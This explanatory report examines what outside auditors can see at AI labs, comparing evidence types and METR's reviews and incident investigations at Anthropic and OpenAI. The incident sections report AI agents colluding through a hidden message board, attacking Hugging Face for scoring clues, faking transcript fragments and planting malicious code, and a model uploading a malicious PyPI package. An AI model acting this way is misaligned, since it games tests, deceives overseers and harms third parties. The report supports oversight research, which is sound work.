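# What auditors can see at AI labs: access to confidential deliberations and security-sensitive records

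## What a governance audit looks for and why the evidence is closed

A governance audit of an AI developer is an outside examination of how the company makes and records its decisions about risk. The developers discussed here build the most capable AI systems, and they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Many of them publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company will test its models for and what it will do about the results. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) counts twelve companies with such a framework in May 2025. Anyone can read the frameworks, but it is much harder to learn whether a company follows its own, because most of the evidence is in minutes, messages and test records that the company does not publish.

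Suppose an auditor wants to know whether anyone overruled a safety objection before a particular model came out. For a similar purpose, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests reading the unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee to find any deployment that went ahead despite a recorded dissenting view or unresolved safety concern. The auditor could start there, but an objection can be dismissed several levels below the board and never appear in the minutes. So she would also ask for the organisation chart and the release procedure, to learn who could approve the release and who had standing to object. She would ask for the approval emails and tickets, the evaluation results that the objector relied on, the message threads where people argued about them, and any report written afterwards. Then she would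 interview the person who objected and the person who decided, preferably separately.

An auditor would learn little from finding only that a manager overruled the objection, since managers often overrule people, sometimes rightly. The auditor still has to establish whether this manager had the authority to decide, whether the objection reached her intact, and what reasons she gave. Gomez and colleagues describe the aim of governance-level auditing similarly, as verifying that the right people make the right decisions with the right information.

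### How it differs from testing a model or reviewing a report

Most outside scrutiny of AI developers is model evaluation. An evaluator gives the model tasks and measures what it does, such as whether it can write working attack code or whether a determined user can get past its refusals. *Auditing large language models* (2023) calls governance audits process-oriented and audits of models and applications performance-oriented. Gomez and colleagues add a layer between model and governance audits, the system-level audit, in which auditors check whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in live operation. Their governance layer covers board oversight, the authority to deploy, compliance with the company's own commitments, and the accuracy of what the company tells outsiders.

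They rate governance audits as the cheapest of the three and the least disruptive to a release schedule. The findings also stay current longer, since a company changes its lines of authority less often than its models. The weakness is that a company can have good paperwork and still have controls that don't work. Their example is Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which an auditor who read only the committee papers could have missed.

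*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for regular outside audits of the leading developers, calls this general mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. A technical evaluator can make it just as easily, by measuring a model's capabilities accurately but never learning that the company released the model against the advice of its own safety staff. Brundage and colleagues surveyed third-party assessment in December 2025 and found that it focused on technical systems, often on models alone, with comparatively little attention to how the companies govern risk.

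In a third kind of work, which can be mistaken for a governance audit, the developer writes its own account of a risk and an outsider judges the reasoning. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mostly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and inspected little of the sensitive evidence directly. This kind of reviewer starts from what the company decided to write down, whereas a governance auditor starts from a decision and asks for all the records of it, including those that nobody would have put in a report. The boundary is not sharp, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can support.

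The terminology is also unsettled. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" to "audit" for voluntary work, since an audit usually implies a more formal process and a higher level of assurance. They also separate compliance (whether the company follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to manage the risk). An auditor needs to know which of the two she has been hired to judge. In the example of the overruled objection, if the framework lets the chief executive release a model over the safety team's protest, then such a release complies with it, and the auditor's doubts about the rule belong in an adequacy review.

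### Four types of information

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into structural, procedural, operational and technical types. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues adopted these categories, with credit, and worked out what an auditor can no longer do when one type is missing. They were writing about internal auditors, who report to the company's board and whose professional standards call for unrestricted access to whatever the work requires, a starting point that outside auditors lack.

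Structural information describes how a company means to govern itself. It includes organisation charts, policies, board minutes and signed statements by management, and its security sensitivity is fairly low. An auditor needs these records to plan where to look and to tell who was accountable for a release, but on their own they show only what the company intended.

Procedural information covers how the company turns those intentions into routine. At an AI developer it would include the written release procedure, the documentation of the monitoring system, and the emails approving each step. Gomez and colleagues rate it as moderately sensitive, because knowing how a safeguard works helps people get round it. An auditor who cannot see it has to measure conduct against the broad language of the published framework, and cannot judge whether the company designed its controls well.

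Operational information covers what people actually did. It includes interviews, incident records, working messages, and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows one process from beginning to end and notes who does what. Its sensitivity runs from medium to high because staff describe workarounds and failures in it. The case of the overruled objection also depends on this material. Without it, an auditor can confirm that the release procedure contains a safety sign-off but cannot tell whether the sign-off ever stopped a release.

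Technical information includes evaluation results, system logs, training methods and the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. It is the most sensitive type because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues consider technical information essential for auditing models and systems but less critical for auditing governance. That seems right for weights but somewhat understates the importance of evaluation results. An auditor who reads that a researcher objected to a release cannot judge the objection without seeing the test results behind it.

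Homewood and colleagues also give each kind of record a confidentiality rating. For records that bear on an overruled objection, the ratings are these:

| Record | Type | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation chart | Structural | Low |
| Board minutes | Structural | Medium |
| Internal reports, including reports on incidents | Procedural | Low |
| Approval emails, tickets, routine escalations | Procedural | Medium |
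| Staff interviews | Operational | Medium |
| Working emails and message threads | Operational | High |
| Evaluation results | Technical | High |
| System logs | Technical | High |

The types overlap. If a researcher files an objection as a routine escalation ticket, it counts as procedural and medium, but if she types the same words into a team's message thread, it counts as operational and high. Incident records can also fall under either type, since Homewood and colleagues list reports on incidents as procedural, while Gomez and colleagues treat incident records as operational.

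The two papers disagree about board minutes. Gomez and colleagues call structural information the clearest case for unrestricted access, because governance audits are superficial without it and disclosure would cause the company only modest embarrassment. Homewood and colleagues rate minutes as medium. The ratings differ partly because the two groups are measuring different things. Nobody can steal a model with a set of minutes, so a rating based on the risk of theft should be low. But the minutes of a meeting about a disputed release may also contain the launch date of an unannounced product, a lawyer's advice, and a frank description of a safeguard that does not work yet, so the type of document is a poor guide to what a given page contains. The low rating also suits an internal auditor, who already works within the company's security arrangements, better than an external one.

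### Permission to see, to keep and to publish

"Access" covers three separate rights over a record. Permission to see lets the auditor read it, permission to keep lets her take away notes or copies, and permission to publish lets her report what it contains.

A board minute might record that the head of safety asked for two more weeks of testing and that the chief executive declined. The developer might let the auditor read it on a company laptop at its offices, but not copy it or take her notes out of the building. Her contract might also forbid her to quote the minute or describe its contents in anything she publishes. She would then know the answer to her question, but if she may write only that she examined the board minutes for the release, her readers can't distinguish her audit from one in which the minutes showed no problems.

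Because the auditor may not keep anything, she cannot go back to the wording if the company later disputes her account. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their procedures and evidence well enough for another auditor or an oversight body to verify the result, which is difficult when the evidence exists only in the first auditor's memory. They also recommend that access agreements specify what auditors may examine, how they may use and store information, and when the company may widen, restrict or end their access.

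They accept that the public will often get only a redacted or summarised report, while the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator read the whole thing. Homewood and colleagues describe a range of disclosure, from saying nothing, to stating only that a review took place, to publishing a summary or a detailed report. Other industries have long disclosed little. Technology companies advertise their security certificates but show the underlying reports only to people who sign a nondisclosure agreement. Nuclear plants undergo confidential peer reviews through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and a plant may disclose that one happened.

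### Why developers withhold and auditors ask

The reasons that developers have for keeping records closed fall under four heads, and each applies to different records.

- **Theft of intellectual property.** The weights are the obvious target, but know-how about training is valuable too, and an auditor who has learned it cannot hand it back. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading developers have already lost research-related intellectual property to theft. They also mention the worry that information will spill from one company to another when competitors share an auditor.
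- **Security.** Reviewers may learn who supplies the company's hardware and software and how its defences work, and their files then become a target in their own right. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents brought on by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is a count for third parties, with no rate for auditors in particular, so it shows that the risk exists without showing how large it is here. Some safety records are dangerous in themselves, for example a detailed account of how someone might use a model to build a biological weapon.
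- **Legal exposure.** A review may reveal that the company knew of a possible harm and did not respond properly, which could help a plaintiff to prove negligence. Other law restricts what the company may share at all: privacy law protects some datasets, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from certain information.
- **Candour among staff.** People who expect an outsider to read their messages may write less, or take the conversation somewhere that leaves no record. In interviews they may hold back for fear of retaliation, out of concern for their pay, or because they have signed confidentiality agreements. The effect can also go the other way, and Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they never raised with senior management.

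Auditors ask for closed records because outsiders otherwise have only the company's word. A developer that says it weighed every objection before a release may be telling the truth, but it judges its own precautions while trying to ship quickly and hold its market position. Brundage and colleagues add that governance records help an auditor decide how far to trust everything else she receives. She reads a risk assessment differently if she knows who wrote it and what that person stood to gain or lose by its conclusion. They also expect public information to become less useful over time, partly because developers may use some of their most dangerous systems only in-house, where outsiders can't test them. Homewood and colleagues say that directors and senior managers may also be unable to tell whether their own company follows its framework.

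For now, developers mostly decide by contract what an auditor gets. In the December 2025 survey, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no better access than an ordinary user. Those who got more worked under individually negotiated, confidential agreements whose terms the public and regulators could rarely see. Participation was voluntary, evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and a developer could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Homewood and colleagues recommend, as a security measure, that the company be selective about what it shares with a reviewer. That is sensible for model weights, but if it were applied to the message thread in which a manager overruled a safety objection, that manager could be the one choosing the evidence. Courts and legislatures can force the disclosure of some records,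 and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged employee-level access for outside evaluators, a term that no standard yet defines.

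## Document reviews and incident investigations at AI labs

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, an assessment covering four developers, and an investigation of a serious incident at OpenAI. It usually described the terms it worked under, so readers can compare what a company let METR see with what METR felt able to conclude. METR mostly wanted to know how dangerous the models were, and it looked at how a company had made its decisions only where that affected the answer, so none of this work was a governance audit.

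### Anthropic's risk reports

In the first engagement, METR reviewed a document in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process, which began on August 20, 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft and the redactions it planned to make. METR also received an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from the company's tests for misaligned behaviour, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 did not cross one of its capability thresholds. Anthropic also let the team talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, which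 had tested an early version of Opus 4.

A governance auditor would have read the stress-testing critique first, because it gives internal safety staff's judgment of a report their employer was about to publish. But the critique is a formal document, and METR does not mention seeing any of the discussion behind it.

METR then sent Anthropic a list of ten assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each with a short explanation. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything a researcher would consider essential for judging how capable the model might be. METR published the list but could not publish the answers.

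One of the answers, about the model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before it acts), turned out to be doubtful. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, it may learn to leave out its real reasons, which makes the text less useful for checking on the model. Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is the best evidence in the review that an outsider's follow-up questions are worth asking. But METR does not mention having any training records to check the first answer against, and the correction depended on Anthropic re-examining its own work.

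METR tried to check the answers independently by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact the volunteers and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's. METR had also asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to its employees for review. Both precautions are sensible, but they conflict, because employees who have read the answers can no longer give an account that isn't influenced by them.

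METR had to take Anthropic's word on two other points. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The closest it came to a question about governance was asking whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report or its underlying documents. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risk.

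METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems by then. Their nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to examine the review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes.

The second engagement was faster. Anthropic shared its sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on February 11, 2026, and METR sent back its finished review on March 4. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the materials METR received: an unredacted report with five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of the stress-testing team's critique, and replies to more than two dozen questions. It does not mention interviews.

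METR examined all five redactions and thought that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although some of the information in one of them could have been published with little downside. METR acknowledges in its review that it did not assess whether it was appropriate to include or exclude each piece of information that Anthropic had shared in private correspondence but left out of the report. The report doesn't mark these omissions, so readers have no outside opinion on them.

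Private correspondence also affected METR's review. METR had objected that Anthropic should investigate why the new model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR dropped the objection, but the review does not include the explanation. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its published experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's performance. METR did report this disclosure, which made it slightly less worried about the result and slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report might contain undetected errors.

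One passage in the review concerns something close to an internal deliberation. Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher rested mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that better tooling could make it able to do so within three months. According to the system card, the document that Anthropic publishes about a new model, three of the 16 had at first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after someone at the company followed up with them. METR wrote that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and that how much this mattered was very uncertain without a fuller description of the follow-up. The messages or notes from those five exchanges would help a lot in answering that question. The review doesn't indicate whether METR asked for them.

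METR again agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

Anthropic had a general right to veto this review but did not use it, and the only redaction was a rewording of one minor point. METR was also allowed throughout to tell people that it was reviewing the report, which gives some protection against a veto, since people might have noticed if the review never appeared. METR published two versions of the review, one for the draft of February 11 and one for Anthropic's revision of March 3. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first, because it covers the report as METR originally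 received it. This is good practice because Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's criticisms, so a review of the revision alone would have made the company's unaided work look better than it was.

The third review was the most critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and development, where the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research in any field. METR had additional non-public materials and also used non-public information from an earlier review, so it had been able to keep and reuse some of what it learned. It found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR thought the staff survey cited in the report was weak evidence, partly because of its size and framing, and Anthropic's summary of the results had counted one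 missing response as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed only because other evidence had accumulated since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

For a governance auditor, the criticism of the evidence matters more than the agreement, because it concerns how the company reached its decision. A company can reason badly about one model and still be right, but the same reasoning may fail with the next model.

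Two more reviews, both of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, came out about two weeks apart but were done on very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the company's internal version of the report, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, so they did not get that access. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither.

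The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on November 5. It describes a "high-access assessment" in which Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

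*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic's research and development took eleven weeks and included informal Slack polls and interviews with staff. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR had warned in May that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, eleven weeks with access to staff is much more than the single interview of 2025.

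### Four companies in one assessment

Google and Meta appear in this record only through METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic and OpenAI also took part. METR wanted to judge whether the AI agents that these companies used in-house could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its work was progressing.

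METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information could be published, and METR wrote the joint report without the information that the companies withheld. None of the four companies had a right to approve the joint report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. During the same weeks, however, Anthropic held a veto over METR's review of its Opus 4.6 report.

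METR acknowledged that the process favoured the companies. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. A fifth company could therefore have joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn without readers knowing. The companies could also redact or anonymise details about themselves. METR told readers about this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting detail was left out without any note.

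METR also wrote that its dependence on good relations with the companies had influenced its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A reader commenting on the summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems a fair reading of the silent exit, but it fits the publication terms less well, because the companies gave up a veto in those terms.

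METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in early 2026, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The companies' non-public information helped support that conclusion. But the report allows anonymised evidence and avoids comparisons, so readers can learn little from it about how carefully Google in particular had considered the risk.

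### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a place where they could leave one another messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored.

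For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's premises to investigate. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

On July 29 the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. OpenAI also set the period under review, June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, July 7 to 13, and almost all the transcripts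 METR reviewed are from July 7 or later.

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. A governance auditor would have started with those subjects, because the attack came after OpenAI had begun investigating earlier misuse. According to METR's timeline, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system on July 4, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations and replaced the affected system with a fresh copy. OpenAI approved a restart on July 7, and the runs that led to the attack began that day. The timeline does not identify who approved the restart, what that person knew about the earlier misuse, or whether anyone objected.

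The investigators had planned to spend two days on site but spent six over three visits. When they arrived on the evening of July 29, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a reconstruction of part of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts. OpenAI provided the full contents of the board late on the last day, July 31. In their August 1 report, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete their evidence was. Two days later they proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI replied that it would take too long to assemble and invited them back to continue working with the data they had.

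During the second visit, on August 5 and 6, they measured how much was missing from their transcripts. They now had nearly everything that agents had written on the main board, so they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six of the 15. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

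OpenAI had picked those transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. That was a reasonable way to find the most striking ones quickly, and nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI was trying to mislead anyone. But an investigator who had only the selected transcripts could not have known that most of the activity was outside them. The test worked because the board was an independent list to check the transcripts against. An auditor who receives a folder of emails about a disputed release is in the same position as the investigators on their first visit, and needs a comparable list, such as a complete index of the mailbox.

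On August 14 OpenAI agreed to provide most of what the investigators had requested in a revised proposal, and the fuller set was ready for their last visit on August 15 and 16. It contained 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by a simple search for agents that used the board. When the investigators repeated their test, they could trace 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set. Many transcripts still lacked small pieces, so METR estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of activity on the board.

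The new material changed the investigators' account. For example, they had believed a name that appeared throughout the board referred to a phase of a large project. On the third visit, they learned that it belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work. They also discovered that agents had faked small parts of at least 7% of their own transcripts. All the fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out more convincing ones.

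The investigators' time was as limited as their access. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours between them. If they had worked only on site and done nothing else, they would have had to read about eight messages or files a minute to get through the more than 70,000 on the board. But the full board arrived at the end of the first visit, leaving four days to read it, which raises the rate to about twelve a minute. That leaves no time for the 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Around 1,000 of the transcripts were new on the last visit, when the investigators had under three minutes for each.

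The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and checked what they could by hand. They also ran twelve searches of all the material for particular kinds of behaviour, but didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

METR treats this reliance on AI as a serious limitation. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while making an early version of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an attempt to slip harmful code into a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR therefore worries that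 its anecdotes may make the attackers look better than they should.

METR also could not rule out deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, since the model had taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught one. It thought that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI help. Both judgments are probably right, and the obvious remedy is more time, but OpenAI controlled how much time METR had.

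The investigators could not run the research model that drove most of the attack, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. For the days between June 26 and July 6, they saw a single transcript and relied on OpenAI's statement that they were missing no critical steps. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had shortly before called for a more demanding standard, under which investigators could run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and, by the end, nearly complete transcripts of activity on the board.

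OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. METR also admitted that it was aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected judgment calls in the drafting, although it stood by its conclusions. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access of the kind that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The criticism is fair about the scope but less so about the data, because OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to address gaps they had pointed out.

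In its own account, published the same day, OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its analysis and that other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped validate key findings. The METR and Redwood team had not seen this account before publication and had no mandate to check it, so their involvement is not evidence that OpenAI correctly explained why its safeguards failed.

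### The investigation of Anthropic's incidents

By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents of its own. In the one that worried it most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and fifteen outside parties installed it. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had commissioned a broader independent investigation from METR and, by its own account, granted wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff over an initial eight weeks. That is much longer than the six days at OpenAI, but "wide-ranging" doesn't specify who selects the transcripts or whether the investigators may ask about management's decisions.

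Infosecurity Magazine (2026) noted that Anthropic announced the agreement one day after the Financial Times revealed that the company had withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Testing a model before release differs from investigating an incident, but Anthropic decided who got access in both cases. The investigation seems to have no published results as of early November 2026. The Indian Express describes the eleven-week study that METR published on November 5 as separate from this investigation.

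### Board minutes, legal advice and the record so far

Neither of METR's reviews of the sabotage reports lists board minutes or legal advice among the records METR received or requested. METR's description of what OpenAI supplied after the Hugging Face incident does not mention them either, nor do the published summaries of the Frontier Risk Report and the May 2026 review. For the November 2026 review, METR refers to "extensive other non-public data", which could include them. No account mentions a company refusing a request for minutes or legal advice, so these engagements do not show whether a developer would have agreed to provide them.

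| Engagement | Records seen | Refused, unavailable or not requested | Who chose them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, test data, threshold evidence, written answers, one structured interview | No refusal mentioned; no means of verifying compute estimates | Anthropic at first, then METR through follow-up questions; volunteers for interview | About ten weeks |
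| METR on the Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | No refusal or interviews mentioned | Anthropic, then METR through questions | Three weeks |
| METR on automated R&D, May 2026 | Risk report section, additional non-public materials, information from an earlier review | None mentioned in the summary | Anthropic supplied the materials; no selection method in the summary | Not stated in the summary |
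| METR on four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models with raw chains of thought; information on capabilities, use, monitoring and pace | None mentioned in the summary | Each company supplied its own; no selection method in the summary | Four-week assessment window |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident, July to August 2026 | Main message board, about 1,300 transcripts, talks with nine researchers | Main model unavailable; no direct access to systems; broader data not supplied when first proposed; safeguards and remedies out of scope | OpenAI at first; a simple search close to METR's proposal for the last visit | Six days on site, after a plan for two |
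| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report | Everything else | Anthropic | Not stated |
| METR on automated R&D, November 2026 | Private risk report, extensive other non-public data, staff polls and interviews | Not stated | Not stated | Eleven weeks for the wider study |
| METR on Anthropic's incidents, from September 2026 | Transcripts and staff, on Anthropic's description | Not yet public | Not yet public | Eight weeks initially |

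## Board minutes, internal messages and conversations with staff

Before an outsider reads a company's risk report, its writers have settled their disagreements or cut them from the text. To learn what they disagreed about, an auditor needs to read records made while people were still deciding, or talk to those people. For a disputed release, she would want the board's minutes, the papers directors received before the meeting, the messages and draft comments of the staff involved, and interviews. These sources often conflict, partly because people write differently for a court, a board and a colleague.

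### What each record proves

Minutes are good evidence that a board took up a matter and decided it, but much weaker evidence of why. A company secretary or lawyer usually drafts them knowing that shareholders or a court may read them, and the directors approve the text at a later meeting. Most minutes therefore record that the directors discussed a subject but leave out who argued what.

An omission from board minutes can also be evidence. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker, after a deadly listeria outbreak linked to its products. Managers had received alarming reports about food safety, but the minutes from that period contained no sign that anyone had told the board. The Delaware Supreme Court found it reasonable, at that early stage, to infer that the board had not discussed the problem, and let the suit proceed.

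Board papers help show what managers told the directors, which an auditor can compare with what the managers knew. They don't prove that a director read them, and they leave out whatever managers added aloud. Messages and comments on drafts are the best place to look for dissent. But people write them quickly for colleagues who know the background, so an outsider can easily mistake a passing complaint for a considered objection. Interviews cover the phone calls and corridor conversations that nobody wrote down, but they depend on the memories of people who by then know how the decision turned out.

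Suppose the board's risk committee kept a two-sentence minute on the release in which the head of safety asked for two more weeks of testing and the chief executive declined. The minute records that the committee received an update on testing and, after discussion, noted management's decision to release. An auditor can establish from this that the committee knew about the release and recorded no objection, but she can't tell whether it knew that the head of safety had asked for more time.

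She then asks for the board paper, which is a single slide. It describes testing as complete and one result as within tolerance, and doesn't mention the request for more time. Either the directors never heard about the request, or someone raised it aloud and the secretary recorded it only as "discussion". The slide's draft history makes the first more likely. Four days before the meeting, someone on the safety team added a line recommending a delay, and a product manager later deleted it, commenting that the board didn't need this much detail.

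In the message thread, an engineer protests that the team ran some of the final tests on an older version of the model. The head of safety agrees with him, but the following evening she writes that she can accept the release date if monitoring is in place from the day of release. An auditor who received only the first day of messages would report that the safety team opposed the release, while one who received only the second day would report that it consented. If the product manager saw the head of safety's later message before he deleted the line, he may have thought he was updating the slide.

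In her interview, the head of safety says she wrote the second message after the chief executive phoned and told her the date would not move. The chief executive also remembers the call, but remembers her agreeing. Neither kept a note. The auditor can confirm that the call took place and ask colleagues what each of them said about it that week, but she may never learn which account is right. She can still report that the head of safety asked for more time, that the slide omitted the request, and that the minutes don't mention it. She would have found nothing wrong if she had read only the minutes, and might have accused the product manager unfairly if she had seen only the slide's draft history.

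Some mistakes do not appear in any of these records because nobody knew about them when the company made its decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. Anthropic later acknowledged that its February 2026 Risk Report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. An auditor who read every message about the February report would presumably have found no discussion of the gap and would have needed to test the systems to discover it.

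### The statement that the minutes are complete

An auditor who receives a folder of minutes also needs to know whether any are missing. Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem. They read the minutes themselves and require management to sign a letter about what it has handed over.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its Auditing Standard 2805 requires management to state in writing, among other things, that the minutes of shareholder, board and board committee meetings are complete and available. The standard's sample letter allows summaries of recent meetings that don't have minutes yet. If management refuses to provide the written statements, the auditor can't give a clean opinion and ordinarily declines to give any opinion or withdraws from the audit.

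International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 580, which auditors use in many other countries, is more general. Management must state that it has given the auditor all the relevant information and access agreed in the terms of the engagement. If it does not, the auditor must disclaim an opinion. The required statement does not mention minutes, but under ISA 560, auditors read the minutes of meetings held after the end of the accounting period and ask what happened at any meeting that has no minutes yet. In ISA 580's sample letter, management also confirms that the auditor had "unrestricted access to persons within the entity" from whom she needed evidence.

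Neither standard lets the letter replace other audit work, since a management that hid a set of minutes might also sign a false letter. But the letter makes concealment riskier, because someone has to sign it and US securities rules forbid the directors and officers of listed companies to mislead their auditor. The auditor can also check whether any minutes are missing. A board usually approves the minutes of its previous meeting, so the next set will often refer to a missing one. The auditor can also compare the minutes with the board's calendar and with how often each committee is supposed to meet.

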